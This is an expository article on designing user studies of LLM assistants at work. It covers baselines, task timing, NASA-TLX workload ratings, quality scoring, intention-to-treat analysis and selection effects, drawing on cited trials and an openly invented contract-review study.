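# Evaluating LLM-based assistants in professional work: task time, NASA-TLX workload, quality scores and interviews

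## What a user study of an assistant measures

A user study of an AI assistant is an experiment that compares how people do work tasks with the assistant and without it. An assistant here means any tool built on a large language model (software that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in reply to a request) that a person uses while doing a task. Examples include a chatbot that an analyst questions while writing a report and a code-completion tool in a programmer's editor. Researchers typically collect some mix of four kinds of data: how long the work takes, how demanding people find it, how good the result is, and what people say about it in an interview.

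### Why a benchmark score does not answer the question

Developers usually report what a model can do as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. Testers give the model each task and report the share it gets right, without involving any users. A high score therefore does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks, as the glossary of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. Testers give the model the complete question, while a user types some version of it, perhaps without a detail, and then has to decide whether to believe the reply. The tool can also differ from the one tested. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), benchmark results changed with how people accessed the model, including whether it could search.

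*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much a model's accuracy changes when a person uses it. Paid online participants answered questions from a set of 396 multiple-choice items in MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, in conversation with one of two models. Tested alone, the stronger model (GPT-4o) beat the weaker one (Llama-3.1-8b) by 25 percentage points on average. The gap shrank to 9 points for participants who went straight to the chatbot and to 5 points for those who first tried the question themselves. Users introduced ambiguity that the benchmark does not contain, and they caught some of the models' mistakes, which were more frequent with the weaker model. A firm comparing the two models by benchmark score would have expected a much larger difference than its staff would have seen.

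*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) identifies where information was lost when people consulted a model. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. Given the full scenario, three models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but in conversation with participants they did so in only about 66% to 73%. One reason was that people described the scenario incompletely. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. Participants then left out many of the correct suggestions, and fewer than 34.5% of their final answers contained a relevant condition. These were members of the public using models that are now old, so the percentages do not carry over to a law firm in late 2026, but lawyers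 could still give a model incomplete information or drop its correct suggestions.

The most direct evidence for professional work comes from Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either unaided or with one of thirteen models, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. On analytical and writing tasks, the models' output without human help improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best scored above 6. People working with a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had, compared with 3.52 for people working alone. Using a model therefore improved the finished work, but using a better model did not improve it further. Better models did make the work faster, with task time falling by about 8% for each year of model progress.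 Participants used a plain text chatbot with limited access to other tools, so the results do not show how people fare with current systems that operate software themselves.

Users can also do better than the model alone. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026), 112 people answered nine questions about a 406-page flight manual, using the manual, an assistant that retrieved passages from it, or both. At all three model sizes tested, they were more accurate than the same assistant given each question once. People could rephrase a question that had failed, or look up the page. So applying a standard reduction to a benchmark score won't predict how well people perform with an assistant. The study does not show how much the assistant helped, however, because every participant had access to it. Participants answered about 7% of the questions from the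 manual alone, but they chose when to do so, so these answers can't replace a comparison group without the assistant.

### Conditions, baselines and effects

A condition is one of the ways of working that a study compares. The baseline is the condition researchers compare the assistant with, such as the software staff already use.

In a between-subjects design, researchers compare different people who each work in one condition, while in a within-subjects design, every participant works in every condition and researchers compare each person's results across conditions. Chang and colleagues used both. Some participants answered a question alone and then again with the chatbot. This within-subjects comparison measures the chatbot's contribution more precisely because the person's ability is the same both times. The drawback is carry-over, an effect of an earlier condition on behaviour in a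 later one. Chang and colleagues suspected that people who had already committed to an answer would use the chatbot differently, so they had a separate group go straight to it. In within-subjects designs, researchers usually counterbalance, varying the order of conditions and tasks across participants so that order does not favour one condition.

An effect size measures how large the difference between conditions is. Researchers can give it in the original units or relative to the spread between individual results. Across all his tasks, Merali found that assistance raised grades by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale, which is about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how far individual grades typically lie from the average). Points are easier to picture, but using standard deviations makes it easier to compare the result with studies that graded differently. Because an effect can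 also be zero or negative, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" over "uplift", a common word in AI research that assumes an improvement.

A study gives only an estimate of an effect, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain that estimate is. The interval is a range of effect sizes compatible with the data, by convention at the 95% level, which means that if researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the medical experiment, for example, the odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one, with an interval from 1.45 to 2.13. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the whole interval is above 1, so the data are compatible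 with a moderate or large disadvantage for the people using models and fit equality poorly. Small studies produce wide intervals and have low power, meaning that they can easily miss a real effect.

### What each kind of data can show

Task time shows whether people finish sooner, and an employer can convert the difference into money. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, ran a small randomised experiment in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers from the original code. Those working with an AI agent needed less than half the time. Task time alone does not show whether people did the job properly, in this case whether the faster reproductions were as sound as the slower ones.

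The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire from 1988 on which people rate six aspects of a task's workload: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and their own performance. Many researchers simply average the six ratings. The questionnaire can show that two equally fast ways of working feel different to the people doing them. People complete it after the task, so it records the workload as they remember it, and it doesn't record the reasons for their ratings.

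A quality score measures how good the finished work is, using a rating or count made by someone or something other than the participant. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether people saved time by doing worse work. The score covers only the faults or merits that the scorers chose to look for. Participants' own opinions are a poor replacement. In the flight-manual experiment, Froma and colleagues found that users of the smallest model got fewer answers right than users of the two larger ones but were about as satisfied with their model.

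Interviews can explain the task times, workload ratings and quality scores. A participant may say that she saved time on drafting but then spent it checking what the assistant produced. Interviews with a dozen people cannot establish how common that experience is, and an interviewee's guess at the time saved is no substitute for timing the work.

### Laboratory studies, field studies and current practice

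Researchers can collect these data in a laboratory or in the field. In a laboratory study, which may take place in an ordinary office or on a video call, they set the tasks and control the conditions. Everyone does the same tasks under the same rules, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to the assistant. Those tasks tend to be short, though. Merali's took about 26 minutes on average, which he names as a limitation. In a field study, researchers observe people doing their own jobs, with real deadlines and consequences. However, no two people do the same work, and a new manager or an easier month can change the figures as much as the assistant does.

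*The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviews 39 peer-reviewed studies of assistants for software developers, published from 2014 through 2024 and selected from 9,756 database records. Fifteen were laboratory experiments, nine were field studies, and two were field experiments, in which researchers change something in a real workplace and measure the effects. Most of the rest were surveys or simulations of realistic work.

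Time was the most common performance measure, used in 12 of the 39 studies, though not all defined it the same way. Nine laboratory experiments timed people on set programming tasks, one simulation estimated person-days of effort, and another study measured the time from the report of a software problem to its resolution. Self-reports were far more common than any performance measure. Surveys, interviews or similar material featured in 35 studies, often with questions the researchers had written themselves. Only 15 studies used validated instruments, meaning questionnaires or frameworks developed and tested in earlier research, and six of these used the NASA-TLX. Ten studies held interviews.

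Few studies combined these methods. By Mohamed and colleagues' classification, none of the 39 studies collected all four kinds of data. Three recorded both task time and the NASA-TLX. Only one of those also held interviews, and it is listed under neither code quality nor correctness. The count covers a single profession and stops before 2025, so practice elsewhere may differ.

### An invented study of contract reviewers

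A small hypothetical study illustrates how the four kinds of data fit together. A law firm wants to know whether an assistant helps its contract reviewers, who check contracts for problems. Twelve of them take part. In the baseline condition, they use the firm's existing document-search tool. In the other condition, they also have an assistant that can answer questions about the contract. The design is within-subjects, so each reviewer works once in each condition, with a different contract each time. The two contracts are matched for difficulty.

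The researchers planted 20 problem clauses in each contract, such as a notice period that contradicts another one ten pages later, so that scorers have a known answer to count against. Real evaluations also plant errors. For *ContraVis* (2026), a tool that helps lawyers find contradictions in contracts, three lawyers from a large Brazilian firm examined a contract with a planted contradiction about late fees and bounced-cheque penalties. They thought aloud as they worked, which is a good way to learn how lawyers respond to a tool's warnings. But they used the tool for both of their tasks, so the study cannot show whether they would have found fewer contradictions without it.

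Half of the twelve invented reviewers start with the assistant. The researchers also vary which contract comes first, which gives four groups of three:

| Reviewers | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Contract A, with assistant | Contract B, search tool only |
| 4–6 | Contract B, with assistant | Contract A, search tool only |
| 7–9 | Contract A, search tool only | Contract B, with assistant |
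| 10–12 | Contract B, search tool only | Contract A, with assistant |

Six people review each contract with the assistant and six without it, so if contract B is harder, it affects both conditions equally.

Reviewer 1's session begins with consent. She reads what the researchers will record and who will see it, learns that she can stop at any time, and signs. She then fills in a short questionnaire about her experience with contracts and AI tools. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025), which also compared tasks with and without an assistant, gave participants a five-minute training task with sample requests to teach them what the assistant could and could not do. Reviewer 1 does a similar task, followed by a short warm-up contract. The researchers discard her results from the warm-up. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a study of people correcting database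 queries, also discarded warm-up results.

She then reviews contract A with the assistant available, marks every clause she considers a problem and says when she has finished. A screen recording and the software's logs provide the start and end times. She fills in the NASA-TLX straight away, before she has another review to think about. After a break she reviews contract B with the search tool alone and fills in the questionnaire again. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) reports a real study with much the same procedure. It took times from recordings and logs, gave participants the NASA-TLX after every task and interviewed them at the end.

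Reviewer 1's session also ends with a semi-structured interview, in which the researcher has prepared questions but may reorder them and follow up on the answers. He asks which of the assistant's answers she checked, how, and what she did when she disagreed. Later a scorer compares the clauses she marked with the list of planted clauses. Twelve such sessions produce 24 task times, 24 questionnaires, 24 quality scores and 12 interviews.

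## Choosing what the assistant is compared with

If the invented law firm had given its reviewers paper contracts in the baseline condition instead of their usual search tool, the assistant would probably have saved more time, but partly because nobody can search paper. Readers therefore need to know what people used in the baseline condition to interpret an effect.

Most professional work already involves software, so choosing a baseline is harder than in a drug trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run experiments on what AI adds to human performance. Some of these experiments allow the comparison group only basic internet search, while others give it access to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a coding experiment always measures the assistant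 relative to some earlier technology.

### What each baseline estimates

| Baseline | What the comparison estimates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | Everything the assistant adds to unaided work | Whether an ordinary tool would add as much |
| Web search and standard references | What the assistant adds to information people can look up | Whether it beats specialist software |
| The tool now in use | What this employer would gain | What an employer with other tools would gain |
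| A general chatbot | What a specialised assistant adds to a chatbot | Whether either one beats working without AI |
| An earlier version | What the upgrade adds | Whether the earlier version helped |
| A colleague's help | Whether the assistant can stand in for the colleague | What people with nobody to ask would gain |
| The model working alone | What the person adds to the model | What the model adds to the person |

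An employer deciding whether to buy an assistant usually needs a comparison with the tool its staff use now. What the study estimates also depends on whether participants keep that tool in the assistant condition. The twelve invented reviewers keep their search tool, so the firm estimates the effect of adding the assistant. If the firm planned to cancel its search software, it would have to remove the search tool from the assistant condition to estimate the effect of switching.

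In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave fifty US physicians an hour to diagnose up to six patients from written descriptions. All of them could consult their usual references, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Raters who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). Adding GPT-4 to the usual references is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit. Physicians with no other references might have gained more from GPT-4, but few doctors work that way.

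Comparison with the same baseline can give a different result on a different task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked on cases about managing a patient's care, again using conventional resources with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about 119 seconds per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

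If staff already use a general chatbot, comparing a specialised assistant with no AI counts gains they already get from the chatbot as gains from the assistant. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians a customised GPT-4 instructed to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the physician's and comment on where they agreed and disagreed. Physicians who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%. The baseline was the answer-first group's initial answers, written with conventional references, which scored 75%. Nobody in the trial used ordinary GPT-4, so the result does not show how much the special instructions contributed. The answer-first group also had a second look at every case, and some people improve an answer on a second look without any help. A group that revised its answers without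 AI would have shown how much the second look alone improved scores.

An earlier version of the assistant is a useful baseline when the decision is whether to upgrade. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made this kind of comparison in November 2026, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (trains it further). METR randomly assigned them to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a time ratio of 0.55. The ratio applies only to this task, and it does not show how either group would have compared with people working without AI.

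When the baseline is a colleague's help, researchers should count the colleague's time too. For example, if a reviewer works for 50 minutes and a senior lawyer helps for ten of them, the review takes an hour of staff time.

### The model working alone

Goh and colleagues also tested GPT-4 alone on the cases. Its median score was 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians without GPT-4, with an interval from 2 to 30. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored much closer to those without it than to GPT-4 alone.

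*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to do better than both when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested older kinds of AI than today's assistants.

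*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that Goh and colleagues did not measure why physicians using the model scored lower than the model alone. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions. The comparison also favoured the model in two ways. The researchers had developed its prompt over several attempts, while physicians wrote their own as they went. Clinicians had also already summarised each patient's history and test results, so the model did not have to question a patient or decide what was relevant. The model's score of 92% therefore does not show that it would diagnose a hospital's patients well without a doctor.

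Later work suggests that the gap depends on how the person and the model share the task. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the customised model's score when working alone is reported as 87% in the main results and 90% in the abstract. It did not differ significantly from the score of either group of physicians using the model. But the model's score came from only 30 answers, so a modest gap could still exist. In the experiments described earlier, Merali's participants did worse than the best models alone, while Froma and colleagues' participants did better than their assistant.

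For the invented firm, a comparison with the model alone would take little work. The researchers could give the assistant each contract with one fixed instruction, repeating this several times because its answers vary. They could then mix its lists of problem clauses with the reviewers' lists before scoring. They should write the instruction before seeing any results and publish it. They should also count false alarms, since a model that marks every clause would find all 20 planted problems.

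### Unfair baselines

Researchers can make an assistant look better by taking away tools that people in the baseline condition would normally have. A contract reviewer, for example, normally has a search function, earlier contracts and a list of standard clauses. If researchers blocked these to keep the comparison controlled, part of the measured effect would come from the blocking. Researchers sometimes have good reason to restrict tools, such as to stop people in the baseline condition from using a chatbot, but they should report what they removed and whether people normally rely on it.

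Training reviewers in only one condition causes a similar problem. Suppose a trainer introduces the assistant by showing the reviewers how it finds two contradictory notice periods. The reviewers now know how to use the assistant, but they have also had a lesson in spotting contradictions, which would help them with any tool. Even though they already know the search tool, the firm should give them a practice task with it that is as long as the assistant training and uses the same kinds of example.

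A study can miss an assistant's benefits if its participants have had too little training. One of the experts that Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected complete novices to gain little from generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. In the diagnostic trial, 9 of the 25 physicians assigned to GPT-4 had used a language model at most once. Goh and colleagues compared results by experience, but the intervals were too wide to show whether regular users gained more. An employer may well want to know what untrained staff would do with an assistant now, but researchers who want to know what it can do for practised users have to recruit or train some.

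### Manual times that nobody measured

The most serious weakness is a baseline time that comes from memory or has no stated source. *AISSISTANT* (Gaddipati, Keya and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which several language-model agents help researchers write review and perspective papers. Five experts with advanced degrees in data science ran the whole workflow several times. The paper reports that the task took 99 minutes by hand and 34 minutes with the system, or 65.7% less time.

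The paper does not report whether anyone timed the manual work, or who did it. The 99 minutes could be a measurement, an average of five guesses or the researchers' own estimate. The paper also doesn't define the manual task. A publishable review paper normally takes far longer than 99 minutes, so the experts must have had a smaller task in mind, which may not match what the system produced in 34 minutes. If the matching manual task really took 60 minutes, the saving would be 43%. The paper describes the workload as low, but it gives NASA-TLX ratings only for work with the system, and the average for mental demand was 4.0 on a seven-point scale. The study supports the claim that five experienced people could complete the workflow in about half an hour, but the size of the saving is unknown.

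Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, are much more open about their baseline. They spent 14 months in a university's security operations centre, where analysts decide which computer-security alerts are real intrusions. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built a "companion" that gathers the evidence on an alert and drafts a report. During the last four months, other analysts could use it on any tickets (records of individual alerts) they chose. The researchers analysed 108 of these tickets, timing each from when the analyst loaded it into the companion to when they closed the ticket. No system recorded when analysts began working on a ticket by hand, so the manual times are estimates they gave in interviews before they had the companion.

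| Analyst | Tickets | Median minutes with companion | Analyst's estimate by hand | Implied change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 | 10 to 20 | 1% to about 50% less |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 | About 15 for a usual ticket | 49% less |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 | 8 for a routine ticket | 158% more |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 | 20 to 30 for a complex ticket | 3% more to 31% less |

Banstola and colleagues conclude, partly from follow-up interviews, that the companion saved these three analysts about 30% to 50% of their time. A5, for instance, reported saving ten minutes per ticket. As the table shows, the estimates are also compatible with almost no saving for A2 and a large loss for A5, depending on which tickets the analysts brought to the companion. They may have chosen tickets they expected it to handle well. The measured times contain an error in the other direction, because the clock kept running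 through interruptions and shift changes while the estimates covered only working time, and there is no way to tell which error is larger.

The study gives stronger evidence that the analysts found the companion useful. They reused all or part of its draft in 98 of the 108 closing reports, though they kept its verdict on the alert in only 72. The centre could have estimated the time saved by adding a start button to its ticketing system and timing a few weeks of manual work before introducing the companion. Banstola and colleagues ruled out controlled experiments in a working security centre, but a start button would have disturbed the analysts very little.

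Estimates from memory deserve suspicion because professionals can misjudge even work they have just done. In the METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), developers overestimated the effect of AI on their task times by 40 percentage points on average.

### Being offered the assistant and using it

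Some people who are given an assistant never open it. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone assigned to the assistant with everyone assigned to the baseline, regardless of who used the assistant. This estimates the effect of being offered the assistant. The estimate suits an employer, who can offer staff a tool but cannot make them use it well. The effect of using the assistant is different, and can be much larger if many people ignore the tool.

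Researchers undo the randomisation if they drop the non-users to estimate the effect of use. A between-subjects version of the invented study might have six reviewers in each condition and an assistant that has no effect on anyone. Suppose each group contains four reviewers who take 60 minutes and two who take 30, so both groups average 50 minutes. The two fast reviewers in the assistant group see no need for help and never open it. If the researchers drop them, the assistant group's average rises to 60 minutes. The baseline group keeps its two fast reviewers and still averages 50, so the assistant appears to increase task time by 20% even though it has no effect.

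Everett and colleagues' results changed when they excluded physicians who had not followed the procedure on every case. There were six, all in the answer-first group, and some of them had pasted in the patient's description without their own answers. With everyone included, the answer-first group averaged 688 seconds per case and the group that consulted the AI from the start averaged 631, a gap that chance could explain. Without the six, who had evidently been faster than the rest of their group, the answer-first average rose to 723 seconds and the gap became statistically significant. Everett and colleagues kept the six in the main analysis and labelled the result without them as a later check.

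The invented study has a within-subjects design, so dropping a reviewer who didn't use the assistant removes both her assisted time and her baseline time, and the comparison is still between the same people. But it then covers only people who choose to use the assistant, and it can leave more reviewers in one order of conditions than in the other. Dropping only her assisted time would be worse, because the baseline average would then include a reviewer missing from the assisted average.

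Researchers can estimate the effect of use without dropping anyone:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (share using AI when offered it − share using AI in the baseline)

If offering the assistant saves 9 minutes on average, 75% of people take up the offer and nobody in the baseline condition uses AI, the average saving is 12 minutes (9 / 0.75) for those who use the assistant because of the offer. This assumes the offer makes no difference to people who ignore it. In a small study, the result is very imprecise.

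Researchers can make these calculations only if they record who used the assistant. Goh and colleagues saved the chat transcripts, lost three of the 25 to technical faults and found that the other 22 physicians had all used GPT-4. The small effect in their trial therefore cannot be due to physicians not using the chatbot.

### Secret AI use in the baseline condition

People in the baseline condition may also use AI without permission. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected much more of this cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the comparison group probably could not get the drug. The expert was especially worried about comparison groups with internet access, because they can easily open a chatbot. Some people may break the rule without realising it, because search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results.

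If people in the baseline condition secretly use a chatbot, the assistant's effect usually looks smaller than it is. Suppose an assistant saves each user 20 minutes, everyone in the assistant condition uses it, and a quarter of the people in the baseline condition secretly use an equally good chatbot. Their chatbot use lowers the baseline average by 5 minutes, so the researchers measure a saving of 15 minutes instead of 20.

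The experts suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and incentives for following the rules. They also suggested keeping the two groups apart, because people can pass on what they learned from an assistant without sharing the assistant. Some researchers monitor the comparison group and remove people who break the rule. This has the same flaw as dropping non-users, since those who cheat may be the ones who found the task hardest. The experts also suggested an amnesty after the session, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. They meant it to help decide whose data to exclude, but researchers can also keep everyone in and use the admissions to estimate the baseline share in the formula above.

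### When people refuse to work without AI

METR's follow-up to its early-2025 trial shows how a baseline without AI can fail even when researchers assign it at random. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which began in August 2025 and has data from 57 experienced open-source developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the earlier trial. Developers described each task they intended to do on their own projects before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long the task took.

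With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect, and METR does not consider either estimate a reliable measure of how AI affected developers' speed by then.

The main reason is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some people or tasks are systematically missing from a study. More developers than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI, so the experiment was losing the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Random assignment could not correct for this, because METR randomised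 only the tasks that developers submitted.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It attributes the refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but says the lower rate probably contributed. Because pay fell while the tools improved, METR cannot tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

More tasks were lost after assignment because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. If developers tend to abandon longer tasks, the average time without AI will be too low, and the comparison will underestimate how much time AI saves. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed between conditions, and those who ran agents while doing something else found it hard to report their hours.

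METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. That is plausible if AI really would have saved developers more time on the tasks they held back. In an independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for signs of this in the tasks that developers did submit. The estimated speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, 5% on the other tasks and 6% overall. This is only weak support for METR's conclusion, since TFD gave no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference.

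Some developers also told METR that they took on different kinds of task when they had AI, so the measured gain depends on which task list the comparison uses. A note by METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day who writes four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so she now writes four documents and eight code changes. Her old list would have taken eight hours without AI and takes six with it, a 33% gain in productivity. Her new list would have taken twelve hours without AI and takes eight with it, a 50% gain. If she divides her time sensibly, the gain in the value of her work is somewhere between these two figures. An experiment that lets people choose their tasks after they have become used to AI may therefore overstate what AI adds to the value of their work, although missing tasks push the estimate down.

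METR lists six alternatives to its design, each of which gives something up:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, should persuade more people to follow the rules, but each hour of data may cost more.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing removes much of the reason to hold back particular tasks. It makes refusals to take part more likely, and it has lower power.
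- Setting everyone the same task stops people from choosing what to submit, but researchers no longer see them doing their own work.
- Records of real AI use do not require anyone to work without it. They also do not show how long the same work would otherwise have taken.
- Questionnaires are cheap and depend on people's guesses about how they would have worked without AI.
- Tests of what AI agents can complete on their own avoid the problem of recruiting people, and so cannot measure what people gain.

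METR has since tried two of these. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. METR doubts the gains are this large. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and its own staff, who know how wrong such estimates have been, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

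The other is the fixed-task pilot of November 2026, which used an earlier model as its baseline. All participants had AI, so nobody had to agree to work without it. The invented law firm could do the same if its reviewers refused to give up an assistant they already had. The firm would learn whether to pay for the new version, but not whether an assistant makes contract review faster.

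## Choosing tasks, participants and the order of conditions

The invented law firm has chosen its baseline, but it still has to decide which contracts to use, who reviews them and which reviewers use the assistant first. A poor choice can make a useless assistant look helpful or hide the benefit of a good one.

### Set tasks and people's own work

Researchers who give everyone the same tasks can prepare tasks with known answers, but participants lack the background they would have on their own clients or projects. When participants do their own work instead, the tasks vary, so researchers usually assign each task to a condition at random and need many tasks. In METR's early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues first tried to balance the conditions within small blocks of tasks, but switched to a simulated coin flip for each task because the developers' task lists were too short. Participants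 can also withhold tasks from the study, as developers did in METR's later experiment.

Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2025), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, studied 22 employees of the software company SAP on short set tasks and in their normal work. On the set tasks, participants reported a lower workload when they used either the chat or the in-code suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, than when they used neither. In a diary of their normal work, kept between the two test sessions, they rated tasks done with AI as more mentally demanding than tasks done without it. They chose when to use AI in their normal work, perhaps for the harder tasks, so the diary ratings cannot establish that AI made the work more demanding. However, the results from the set tasks alone would have given SAP no reason to investigate whether it did.

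### Sampling, matching and piloting tasks

To get a representative sample of tasks, researchers should start from a list of the work people do. A firm that reviews contracts, for example, could list every contract it reviewed last year, group them by type and length, and draw some at random from each group. A representative sample matters because an assistant's effect varies between tasks. In a trial described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), law students saved between 12% and 37% of their time, depending on the task and the model. Suppose the firm spends 70% of its review time on renewals, where the assistant saves 5%, and 30% on new supplier contracts, where it saves 30%. The overall saving is 12.5% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30%), but researchers who tested only new supplier contracts would measure 30%.

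Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, evaluated an assistant that checks whether a debt-collection case meets the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the person sued does not respond. They drew 200 real cases from a Los Angeles court, removed unsuitable ones, used 20 to develop the assistant and kept 168 for evaluation. Keeping cases back matters because developers tend to adjust an assistant until it handles the examples they are working with. Law students with the assistant checked the average requirement 25.9% faster than those without it. The saving was as high as 34% on requirements that took a lot of searching through documents, so a study of those alone would have overstated the average.

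Researchers should choose tasks before they know how well the assistant does them, because picking tasks that it does well, or that it cannot do, distorts the result. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) used an adapted hiring test for data scientists that neither a person nor a model could complete adequately alone in 30 minutes. This is a sensible way to study what people prioritise under time pressure, but it cannot show how much time an assistant saves across a whole job. Published benchmark tasks, which Brandebusemeyer and colleagues used for programming, are risky because the model's training data may include the solutions.

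A company testing its own product has a reason to choose tasks that favour it. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, tested an AI tool made by their employer, the design-software company Figma. They asked professional designers which tasks come up when revising a social media app, and used the answers to choose three kinds of change. But participants received a picture of the finished design and had to reproduce it. The study therefore measured how fast people carry out a known change, and left out the work of deciding what to change.

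In a within-subjects study, each reviewer needs two different contracts, because she would remember the problems if she reviewed the same one twice. The contracts should match in type, length, and the number and kind of planted problems. Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026) made a matched pair of photographs for *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* by shifting exposure and colour balance in opposite directions, so that one was too dark and cold and the other too bright and warm. The firm could similarly plant contradictory notice periods in contract A and contradictory payment dates in contract B.

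Tasks that look similar can differ in difficulty. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues selected tasks with similar code metrics, such as length and complexity, yet participants took longer on debugging than on coding and completed it less often. A pilot, in which a few people outside the main study try the tasks, can reveal such differences. The firm should have its pilot reviewers check both contracts without the assistant, and record how long they take and how many problems they find.

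Pilots also show whether tasks fit the session. In the pilots for *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, people took much longer without a model, so the researchers gave each participant only one task without a model and three with one. Participants still completed only 5 of 16 tasks without the model, compared with 32 of 43 with it. Tasks can also be too easy. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 68.1% of the documents written for one task received the maximum score of 20, which left little room for any condition to score higher.

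### When students can stand in for professionals

Professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers often use students. *The Price of Using Students* (2018) counted 1,752 participants in software-engineering experiments from three journals, of whom only 139, or 8%, were professionals.

Students are a reasonable substitute when the task needs only skills they have and the tool is new to both groups. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) describes an earlier comparison in which graduate students and professionals wrote code of similar quality while applying an unfamiliar technique. In the paper's own data, 62 undergraduates outperformed 42 professionals at fixing bugs without AI. But the students had ten minutes per bug (40 minutes for four), while the professionals had seven and a half (45 minutes for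 six), and the researchers interrupted the professionals three times. The students had also received training and practised in four earlier sessions. The result is therefore weak evidence that students are as good as professionals at this task.

Two equally skilled groups might not benefit equally from an assistant. Stewart and colleagues recruited 50 product designers and 50 product managers. Among participants who finished the tasks, those with the AI tool took about 20% less time overall, but product managers saved the most time and designers showed no significant overall saving. A study that used managers in place of designers would have overstated how much time designers save.

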